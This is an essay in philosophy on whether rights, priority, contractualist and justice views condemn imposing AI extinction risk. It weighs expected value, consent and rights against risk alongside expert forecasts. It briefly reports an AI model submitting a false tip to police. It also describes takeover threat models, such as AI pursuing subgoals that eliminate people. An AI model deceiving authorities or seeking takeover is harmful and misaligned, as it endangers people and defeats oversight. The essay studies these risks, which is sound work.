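# Whether rights, priority and justice views also condemn imposing extinction risk through AI

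## The question and the moral views it involves

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the probability that every living human dies as a result of AI. Moral philosophers disagree about whether anyone may create such a risk, and about how much money and effort should go to reducing it. Many of those who rank it above other problems argue from expected value: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Critics reply that this argument rests on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number of lives. Defenders often respond that the case doesn't depend on this calculation, since extinction would also violate everyone's rights, kill the people who are already worst off and end every effort to repair past wrongs. This response is a convergence claim, because it holds that non-aggregative views, which do not let many small claims add up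 to outweigh one large claim, also condemn imposing extinction risk or give it great weight, as expected value reasoning does.

In October 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach and greatly increase economic growth. The company also reported concerns, inside and outside the firm, that advanced systems without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), an ABC News report on the filing, included a much smaller harm. Philadelphia police officials said that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July. A developer may therefore build something that could benefit billions of people but might kill everyone, while AI is already harming people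 in more ordinary ways.

### Adding it up

Put some invented numbers on the choice. Eight billion people are alive. With probability 99% the new system works and gives each of them five extra years of life. With probability 1% it kills them all at once, at a cost of forty remaining years each. The expected gain per person, in years, is

0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 40 = 4.55

or about 36 billion life-years for everyone together, and the ranking favours building. The verdict reverses once the chance of death passes one in nine. That threshold lies inside the range of 10% to 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given for AI destroying humanity, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also weighs the gamble by its effects on people now alive; Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares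 it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise prove fatal.

Counting people not yet born changes the answer again. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill that the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion, which they consider very conservative. A 1% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of a trillion lives, which is far greater than a loss of 36 billion life-years.

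The people AI harms today barely affect the result in either version. If a thousand people each lose ten years of life, the total loss is 10,000 life-years, about one part in 3.6 million of the gain from building.

### Late Train and the separateness of persons

Critics can accept every number above and still object to adding them together. A thousand damaged lives look negligible only because the sum pools everyone's years into one total. Emma Curran, a philosopher at Oxford, illustrates the objection with a case she calls Late Train. A bystander sees a driverless train heading for an unconscious man on the track. She can pull a lever that works a remote brake, which would save the man but make all N passengers somewhat late. Suppose the delay slightly reduces each passenger's well-being. Then, for a large enough N, the passengers' combined loss is greater than the loss from the man's death,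 and a ranking by total value favours letting the train run him over.

Curran thinks the bystander clearly must pull the lever, however large N becomes. She can accept that the outcome might be better in total if the man died, because her claim is about what the bystander is obliged to do.

Philosophers often trace the mistake to neglect of the separateness of persons. A trip to the dentist makes sense because the person who endures it later has the healthy teeth. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the greatest total well-being, extends this reasoning to a whole society, as if society were a single person, but nobody on the train suffers the sum of the delays. Robert Nozick added that a person whom others use for their own benefit "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". *Separateness of persons*, an essay from an online guide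 to utilitarianism that Richard Y. Chappell co-wrote, includes both remarks and then disputes them.

Utilitarians have serious replies to the objection that they ignore the separateness of persons. They can treat each person's welfare as a distinct good and regret every loss, yet still weigh one against another. Anyone who supports taxing high earners to help people in need already accepts that one person may be made worse off to help someone else. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, likewise denies that the separateness of persons is a reason to reject aggregation, the adding of different people's gains and losses into one total.

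Derek Parfit's argument, which the essay retells, is harder to dismiss. It concerns the rule that we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. If a community of just over a million people followed this rule once for each member, everyone would gain a year. If they chose the minutes every time, everyone would gain about two years, because a year contains only about half a million minutes. The rule therefore leaves everyone worse off. It is less clear whether the argument applies to a choice that comes only once. The essay argues that it does, since an extra minute is worth the same however often the choice is made. A defender of the separateness of persons can answer that the people who lose the minutes in Parfit's community also get the years, while the man on the track gets nothing in return.

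Many philosophers allow people's complaints to be added together in some cases. A complaint is one person's objection to an act or rule, and it is stronger the more that person stands to lose by it. Under partial aggregation, complaints add up only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest complaint on the other side. Ten people facing quadriplegia may together outweigh one person facing death, while ten million passengers facing a delay may not.

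### Four families of moral view

On a rights view, each person has claims that limit what others may do to them, even when ignoring those limits would produce more good overall. A surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five, because the killing wrongs that patient, and it would still be wrong if more people needed organs.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Thomas Nagel imagined a parent choosing a home for two children, one healthy and one with a serious health condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) sets out the case with numbers that Parfit later added. In the city, near treatment, the healthy child has a well-being of 20 and the sick child 10. In the suburb, they have 25 and 9. Total well-being is higher in the suburb, at 34 compared with 30, but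 a parent who gives enough extra weight to the sick child would choose the city.

This view is non-aggregative only in a loose sense. In its standard form it adds across persons just as utilitarianism does, after first passing each person's well-being, w, through a function g that rises more and more slowly:

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

The result depends on g. If g is the square root, Nagel's family still goes to the suburb (8 against about 7.63), but if g(w) is −1/w, the city narrowly wins (−0.150 against −0.151). As long as the weights are finite, enough small benefits to people who are better off can outweigh any one person's loss, so the view again favors letting a long enough train run over the man. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* argues that prioritarianism fails to take the distinction between persons seriously in ways that closely parallel utilitarianism's failure.

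T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so a contractualist compares individual objections without adding them together. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* gives the example of a choice between sparing a hundred people a headache and saving one other person's life. The contractualist saves the one person, because death is worse than any one of the headaches.

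Corrective justice concerns what wrongdoers owe to the people they have wronged. A driver who carelessly wrecks a neighbour's fence owes that neighbour a new one, but a richer passer-by does not. The debt depends on who did what to whom, and it stands even if the money would do more good elsewhere. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, and payment might also fail well short of extinction. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

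### Ex ante and ex post

Anyone applying these views to a risky act has to decide whether to judge it ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by how people fare in the outcomes it may lead to.

Curran uses a case about a pill to show how much the ex ante and ex post readings can differ. A million people are at risk of a fatal disease, and without treatment exactly one of them will die, though nobody can tell who. The pill removes the risk but causes nausea. For each person, the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million chance of the disease, but far less bad than the disease itself. Ex ante, all million people have a complaint against the pill, and nobody has a complaint against withholding it. Ex post, one person has a complaint of certain death against withholding the pill, and a million people have complaints of nausea against giving it. A contractualist who compares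 complaints one by one therefore gives out the pill on the ex post reading and withholds it on the ex ante reading.

The change comes from how one identifies the person who complains. Ex ante, the complaints belong to people one could name in advance. Ex post, they belong to whoever turns out to fill a certain role, such as "the person who would die if not treated". The two approaches differ similarly on the developer's gamble. On the invented numbers above, everyone alive has better prospects if the developer builds, but if the system kills them, they would all have been better off had the developer stopped.

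### Imposing a risk and failing to prevent one

If the bystander in Late Train leaves the lever alone, she fails to protect the man from a harm that was already on its way, but she did not put him in danger. Imposing a risk means exposing others to a possible harm by one's own act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on contractualism gives an example. Jeb, an Amish farmer, lives under the flight path between two cities. Nobody consulted him about the route, and he wants nothing to do with air travel. Debris from a plane falls on him and kills him. Jeb had a complaint even before the accident, because the flights exposed him to a chance of death and offered him nothing he regarded as a benefit.

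People inside the industry have made a similar complaint about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that AI labs are gambling with our lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

Unlike a lab, a charitable foundation that spends everything on malaria nets and nothing on AI safety does not put anyone's life at risk. If it acts wrongly, it does so by neglecting a duty to help. Under Scanlon's Rescue Principle, for example, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad when one could do so at slight or even moderate sacrifice. This principle limits the sacrifice required, but does not by itself rank the people who need rescue.

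The distinction matters more to some families of moral views than to others. A right against being endangered applies most directly to whoever creates the danger, and under corrective justice nobody owes anything until someone has done wrong. Contractualists can object both to Jeb's flight path and to a bystander's refusal to pull a lever. Prioritarianism in its usual form only ranks outcomes, regardless of who brought them about, so a prioritarian who wants to hold the lab to a stricter standard than the foundation has to add a separate principle.

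### Three versions of the convergence claim

To say that all these views "condemn" extinction risk from AI could therefore mean any of the following:

(a) Imposing the risk is wrong.

(b) There is a strong duty to reduce the risk, which binds even people who did nothing to create it.

(c) That duty comes before duties about present harms.

The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* comes close to (a). A reader who builds no AI could agree with it and do nothing more, because they already obey a ban on building it. Conversely, a strong duty to reduce the risk does not make imposing the risk wrong. On the invented numbers, if only living people are counted, the developer maximizes expected value by building and also spending heavily on shrinking the 1%.

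Putting that duty ahead of relieving present harms requires a further argument, because the same money could go to people whose need is certain. Curran argues that non-aggregative views favour those people, and that in a case she calls Catastrophic Risk, these views require a philanthropist to pay to treat ten dying patients instead of funding AI security research.

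## The argument that every major moral view condemns the risk

The ten patients in Curran's case could recover this year and still die if AI later killed everyone. Defenders of the convergence claim start from facts of this kind. In its strongest form, their argument has three moral premises: extinction would kill the worst off along with everyone else, violate everyone's right to life, and end every effort to repair past wrongs. It also depends on the factual premise that AI has a real chance of causing extinction.

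None of the moral premises mentions future generations or requires adding up lives. If they all hold, imposing the risk is wrong on the rights, priority and justice views alike, so a person who can't decide between those views doesn't have to.

### The moral premises

The premise about the worst off is true by definition. Someone who cares most about a child in a refugee camp has to care about extinction, because it would kill the child. But this doesn't show how much the child would lose compared with people who are better off, or how much the child might gain if AI goes well.

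The premise about rights needs an extra step. Killing people without their consent violates their right to life, but AI developers aren't trying to kill anyone, and on most estimates humanity will most likely survive. To condemn the developers, a defender of the argument has to move from a right not to be killed to a right not to be exposed to a risk of death. Defenders usually do this by pointing out that nobody agreed to the risk, a complaint the mathematician Olle Häggström also makes.

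Compensating people for past wrongs takes time, and extinction would end the process early. Suppose a man bets all the money he owes his neighbour at a casino. He wrongs the neighbour even if he wins, because he risked the repayment without asking. By the same reasoning, a government that owes such compensation shouldn't risk the survival of everyone it owes. The argument applies best to people and institutions that owe compensation themselves, and a start-up founded last year may not owe any.

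### Russian roulette without permission

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, objects to the lack of consent. In an interview summarised in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, he said that the heads of AI companies are playing Russian roulette with every human being on Earth, "without our permission". He used the same image at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, he called it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to allow this.

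In Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Russell says he thinks each of the executives wants to stop but can't do so alone, because investors would fire them. An executive might also conclude that stopping would save nobody, since a rival would build the same system. That is a serious defence for anyone who judges acts by their results, but a much weaker one on a rights view, where I may not point a loaded revolver at a stranger merely because someone else would otherwise do it.

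Consent also appears in the best-known recent campaign. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), has more than 71,000 signatories. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Even a system that every scientist thought safe would therefore need the public's support.

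The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK". His remark appears in a press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which also reports a US poll. In the poll, 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Public support is a weaker test than individual consent, however. Jeb, the farmer under the flight path, never agreed to the flights, and a vote by his neighbours wouldn't change that.

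The signatories include the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and evangelical leaders. The breadth of this coalition is weak evidence for the convergence claim, because its members had several reasons to sign besides extinction risk. The statement lists economic obsolescence and losses of freedom, dignity and control before extinction. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, spoke of human rights, inequality and justice but didn't mention extinction.

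In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

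Another argument addressed to the living concerns repetition. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that the danger "concerns us and our loved ones" and compares accepting extinction risks to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for prize money. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving all hundred rounds is

(5/6)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 83 million

The essay concludes that people must refuse such risks now, unless AI lowers the overall risk of extinction or the alternative is a fate worse than extinction. A commenter replies that building AI successfully might not be just one more gamble in a series, since it could lead to a world robustly safe from such gambles. If that is right, the argument from repetition fails, but the objection that nobody consented to this gamble still applies.

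### Toby Ord's five grounds

Concern for the living predates these campaigns. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord discussed five moral foundations for reducing existential risk. *Ethics of existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them as the future, the present, the past, civilisational virtue and cosmic significance.

Concern for the present covers everyone who would die. The past matters because a catastrophe could destroy what earlier generations handed down to this one, which the abstract to Ord (2020), in *Existential risk*, calls "the betrayal of our past". Virtue concerns humanity's character. A civilisation that risks its survival for slightly faster growth is reckless, much as a person who took such a risk would be, whatever the size of the loss.

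These grounds only partly match the three moral premises. Betraying one's ancestors is different from failing to compensate someone one has wronged, so Ord's appeal to the past is at best loosely related to corrective justice. He also mostly explains why preventing a catastrophe is valuable, whereas Russell accuses particular people of wrongdoing. Ord often appeals to the future as well. He defines existential risks as those that could destroy humanity's long-term potential, and in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* he asks how to "protect our present and thereby protect our future".

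### From future trillions to the living

Campaigners now say much less about the distant future, most likely because the risk seems much closer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives Ord's 2020 estimate as a one in six chance of extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about ten percentage points. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has since put the risk from AI at more than 10% within a decade. Most of the people who would die in an extinction in 2035 are already alive, whereas many of the victims of one in 2095 haven't been born yet.

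An advocate can also leave out the trillions of people who might live in the future, and so avoid an argument about tiny probabilities, because a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. Politics probably also encouraged the focus on living people, since Bannon and Rice may disagree about the value of people who don't exist yet but can both object to a risk to their own lives.

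The change was already visible in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* listed extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war without mentioning future generations. Some critics still attack the older argument. Benthall (2026), for example, in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, counts all the lives between the catastrophe and the sun burning out as the lives at stake.

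Leaving out future people doesn't remove aggregation, though. The figure of 800 million is still an expected value, but it covers only people now alive. Scher and colleagues also aggregate when they compare numbers of fatalities. A non-aggregative argument has to begin with one person's 10% chance of death and explain why that person can object to it.

### How likely extinction is

The factual premise needs an explanation of how AI could kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, thinks a system could adopt subgoals that lead it to get rid of people, even if no human user meant any harm (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Extinction could also be a side effect of a powerful system pursuing goals that take no account of human survival.

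People close to the technology give very different probabilities. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from laboratory researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk at about 50%, with no stated time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Older estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, though not everyone on the list means the same thing by "doom".

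In surveys, at least, many people answer the same question. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled people who attended a summit on existential risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) draws on a standing panel that includes AI experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read each other's reasons between rounds. Metaculus, an online platform, pools its users' forecasts.

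| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* | 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34%, range 5–95% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
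| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Mean about 5% from all causes, including about 3 points from AI |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, within five years | Mean 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, under business as usual |

None of these figures is the probability that AI kills every living human. The 21.5% is a poor guide to it, because that figure also covers large enough financial losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are more helpful, because a sudden extinction would also kill more than 10% of people. Its experts' median estimates for sudden extinction therefore can't be higher than 2% or 10%, and may be far lower.

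The safety leaders' 25% includes disempowerment, in which people lose control of their future but may survive. One respondent put extinction below 10%. In the discussion under the survey, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover has about a one-in-four chance of causing human extinction within the following 300 years. Multiplying the two estimates gives about a 9% chance of extinction. The sample is self-selected, as the organisers acknowledge, since people who think existential risk is remote seldom attend a summit about it.

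Much of the public debate still relies on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which predates most of the recent progress. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered one question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

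O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, tried to avoid that problem by asking researchers to name their greatest worry in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use. The sample of 4,260 people was large, but the response rate was 7.6% and the fieldwork dates from mid-2024. The question also doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is, since someone who gives it a 5% chance could still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

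*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that expert estimates of the risk vary partly because many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Skepticism could also cause the lack of exposure, because people who find those ideas implausible have less reason to study them.

Russell himself doubts that anyone can calculate the risk reliably. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports his testimony of December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman. Russell said that humanity would accept a risk closer to one in 100 million a year, and that nothing the experts say suggests the actual risk is near that low. A 10% chance spread over a decade is about 1% a year, which is a million times that limit. Even the Metaculus figure for AI, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 40,000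 times the limit.

Russell's approach puts the burden of proof on the people who create the risk, so the factual premise no longer requires an exact probability, but it still requires some evidence of danger. Otherwise the standard would block any new technology that somebody could tell a frightening story about, because no developer can prove safety to eight decimal places.

### Those who reject the factual premise

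In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they reject "technological determinism", the idea that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics share this mistake. In their view, people and organisations adapt slowly, which limits how fast AI can change the world. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected them.

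*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued against treating AI as something like a separate species. Their newer essay recommends many defences against AI risks, above all making society more resilient, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stop the technology from advancing.

This is a serious challenge to forecasts of sudden takeover, but it doesn't establish that the risk is below Russell's limit, and Kapoor and colleagues don't give a probability. Someone could accept everything they say about slow-moving institutions, put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand, and still think developers have no right to impose it. That complaint would be much harder to take seriously if the chance were one in a billion.

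Other sceptics think the danger lies elsewhere. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. If he is right, AI's victims will be particular groups, and the claim that everyone faces the same threat is much weaker. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Companies may well profit from sounding powerful, but that doesn't make the story false. Ball's account also fits poorly with the case of Jacob Coxon, who resigned in protest after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Geudens (2026) in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*.

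### Beyond a shared dislike of mass death

Almost everyone agrees that it would be terrible if everyone died in a catastrophe. The philosopher Émile Torres calls this the default view. It also applies to an asteroid strike, though an asteroid can't violate anyone's rights. Anyone who argues that a moral view condemns AI developers has to explain why, on that view, it is wrong to create a risk of that outcome, even if the catastrophe never happens and everyone lives longer.

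A rights-based objection to AI risk shouldn't also rule out ordinary activities such as driving. Drivers expose pedestrians to a small chance of death without asking them, but few people think driving violates rights. A defender of the objection therefore has to explain what makes AI different. Perhaps the risk is too large, or perhaps it matters that pedestrians can stay off the road but nobody can avoid the risk from AI.

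Suppose a developer exposed one stranger, without consent, to a 10% chance of death in return for a 90% chance of a longer life. If that is wrong, each of the eight billion people alive has the same complaint against a developer who does it to everyone, and the objection doesn't require adding their complaints together. If it is acceptable for one stranger and wrong only when imposed on eight billion people, the objection does depend on the total. A defender of the argument could reply that the one-person case leaves something out, because one death doesn't end all efforts at repair, as extinction would. But the defender then has to say who is entitled to complain about that loss.

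## Rights against being exposed to a risk of death

Suppose the developer exposes one stranger to that 10% chance of death, and the stranger survives. If the stranger has only a right not to be killed, they have no complaint. If they also have a right not to be endangered, the developer infringed it as soon as it took the risk. If only the harm counts, an AI company wrongs nobody unless its system turns out to be unsafe, and if the system kills everyone, nobody is left to object.

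### Harm and risk

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, holds that people have a claim that others not cause them harm. Her test case is a man who comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hallway. One evening, through an unpredictable string of coincidences, the switch releases a flash of electricity in the house next door and badly burns his neighbour. Thomson thinks the man infringed the neighbour's claim, although he wasn't at fault. Anyone who knew what the switch would do would tell him that he ought not to flip it, and it would be strange to add that this became true only once he was told.

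This view makes people's rights depend on facts that nobody yet knows. A careful, well-meaning developer of an AI system infringes eight billion claims if the system kills everyone, and none of them if it doesn't. The view is coherent as an account of who has wronged whom, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to switch the system on. It also provides no objection to a reckless gamble that happens to turn out well.

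Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, starts from such a gamble, in which a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The chamber turns out to be empty, and the neighbour never learns about it. Yet no amount of fun could justify what the man did. A bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him afterwards. Smith takes these as signs that the man infringed a right, and the obvious candidate is a right against being subjected to a risk of harm by others.

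The philosopher John Oberdiek explains the wrong differently. He thinks a risk can itself be a harm, because it reduces a person's autonomy. If one of three paths through a wood hides a trap, a walker who takes another path comes home unhurt, but she had fewer safe paths than she thought. On this account extinction risk is unusually bad, since people have no option that avoids it. Rowe argues in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* that Oberdiek's account and two similar ones fail, whether one understands risk subjectively or objectively. But a right against risk does not require risk to be a harm, because people can infringe rights without harming anyone, as a stranger does by sleeping in someone's empty house and leaving no trace.

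### The paralysis problem

A right against every risk would forbid almost everything, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. In Smith's example, putting bread in a toaster carries some chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills the neighbour, but nobody thinks the neighbour has a right that the toaster stay off. Such a right would also forbid driving through a town, which is far more dangerous. Holm's *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions. The first sets a threshold below which a risk infringes no right. The second accepts that small risks infringe rights but treats many infringements as permissible, with a duty to compensate. That duty could not be met after extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

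The philosopher David McCarthy accepts that making toast infringes the neighbour's rights but denies that it is therefore wrong. A man who falls ill may take someone else's medicine without asking if nothing else will save his life, even though he infringes the owner's rights. McCarthy thinks imposing a risk is likewise permissible when the reasons for it sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person who bears it. Critics reply that rights carry little weight if a desire for toast can override them.

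On this view, an AI developer infringes the rights of eight billion people. But anyone who makes breakfast also infringes the rights of every neighbour, so the infringements alone don't show that either act is wrong. That depends on whether the benefits are large enough, and a developer who may cure major diseases has a far better case than someone making breakfast. A rights theorist who accepts this view ends up doing much the same weighing as the developer.

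### A limit on probability

Suppose people have a right only against high risks. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked how small the chance of a harm must be before imposing it stops violating the victim's rights. He considered a limit on expected harm, so that the permitted probability falls as the harm gets worse. If death costs someone forty years of life, a one-in-a-million chance of death is an expected loss of about 21 minutes, and a 1% chance about 146 days. A limit between the two would let people drive but forbid an AI developer from imposing what it thought was a 1% risk of death.

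Nozick saw a difficulty with any such limit. The tradition he was defending holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If it sets no minimum for certain harms, it has no obvious reason to set one for merely possible harms.

Smith adds two puzzles. In one, a man picks a revolver at random from a hundred thousand and fires it at his sleeping neighbour. Each revolver has six chambers and only one revolver holds a bullet, so the chance of death is 1 in 600,000. If people have a right only against risks above 1 in 500,000, he infringes no right, yet it still seems that a bystander may use force to stop him.

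McCarthy's explanation is that the man with the revolver intends to impose a risk, while the man with the toaster doesn't. Smith answers with a variation in which the toaster is broken and somebody offers the man a slice of toast if he will play the game with the hundred thousand revolvers. He only wants toast and has no wish to endanger his neighbour, but he behaves hardly any better than before. Similarly, AI developers want a useful product and would gladly do without the danger. Their good intentions don't excuse the danger, though the product may be a much better reason for imposing it than toast is.

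In the other puzzle, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, where it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of harming one neighbour, or in a river, where it has a 1-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the limit on the risk he may impose on any one person lies between those figures, he may use the river but not the pond, although dumping in the river is about 63% likely to harm somebody.

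Extinction risk does not raise this second puzzle because it is an all-or-nothing risk, meaning that it kills either everyone exposed to it or no one. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, each person faces a 10% chance of death, and that chance is no smaller because eight billion people are exposed. Limits on the risk imposed on each person therefore work better against AI developers than against polluters.

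The revolver case leaves it unclear whether developers who reduced the extinction risk to one in a million would be doing something more like making toast or playing roulette. Smith argues that risk has a second sense besides probability, which depends on how much explanation a bad outcome would need. If the neighbour died in the roulette game, nobody would ask how it could happen, however many revolvers there were, but if he died because of the toaster, people would look for faulty wiring, a gas leak or some other reason the fire spread. Smith proposes that people have a right against risks whose bad outcome would be normal, meaning that it would need no special explanation.

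On Smith's proposal, whether AI developers infringe people's rights depends on how much explanation human extinction would need. Häggström argues that a superintelligent system may well develop goals at odds with human welfare unless its makers succeed in aligning it. If so, extinction would need no more explanation than the neighbour's death at roulette, and developers would infringe everyone's rights even if extinction were very unlikely. Kapoor and his colleagues expect people and institutions to slow AI down at many points. If they are right, extinction would probably require several of those barriers to fail together, just as a fatal toaster fire requires several things to go wrong at once. A rights theorist who adopts Smith's test therefore still has to settle how advanced AI would behave.

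### Fair exchange

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that each person has a right not to be exposed to danger by others. The right is defeasible, meaning other considerations can override it, and the task is to say when they do. Part of his answer is that people can exchange risks. One person may drive and endanger another because the other may drive too. Since the risks and benefits in a modern society differ in kind, Hansson widens the condition: an exposure is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

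AI developers fail the simple version of this test, since almost nobody else can impose an extinction risk on them in return. They might pass the wider version. If AI gave everyone five healthy years, each person would receive a substantial benefit in return for bearing the risk. But the system would also have to be equitable, which a company can't show by pointing to total benefits. The company would need a way to get the cures to people who can't afford them, and an answer to people like Jeb, the farmer under the flight path, who don't regard the product as a benefit. At present, investors stand to receive the expected profits while everyone bears the risk of death. Fair exchange could in principle justify building AI, but no company can meet the conditions for it on its own.

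### The taxi and the Faust parameter

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares Sam Altman's decision at OpenAI about whether to release GPT-5, which he then still faced, with a decision in a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks the three passengers, all from one family, whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

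Häggström thinks three differences make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the taxi driver's. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. Far more is at stake with AI. The driver also asks permission, while Altman had asked very few people, or none.

The difference in stakes helps him less than he suggests, because the possible benefits are also far greater. The passengers should refuse simply because saving five minutes is not nearly worth a 1% chance of death. To isolate the question of permission, suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and jumping the bridge is the only way to reach a hospital in time. The jump may now be worth the risk, but the driver should still ask the other two.

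Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. They thought this very unlikely, but in their report on the question they called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged that the model probably couldn't yet replicate and gather resources on its own, and said that further research was needed. OpenAI still released the model. Neither disaster happened, but that doesn't justify having imposed the risk.

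No one can demand zero risk. Häggström wouldn't object to a 10⁻³⁰ chance that GPT-5 ends civilisation, since crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of starting a global catastrophe. If the chance were one in a million, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be 8,000. He takes that figure seriously but won't base a prohibition on it alone, because philosophers still dispute whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

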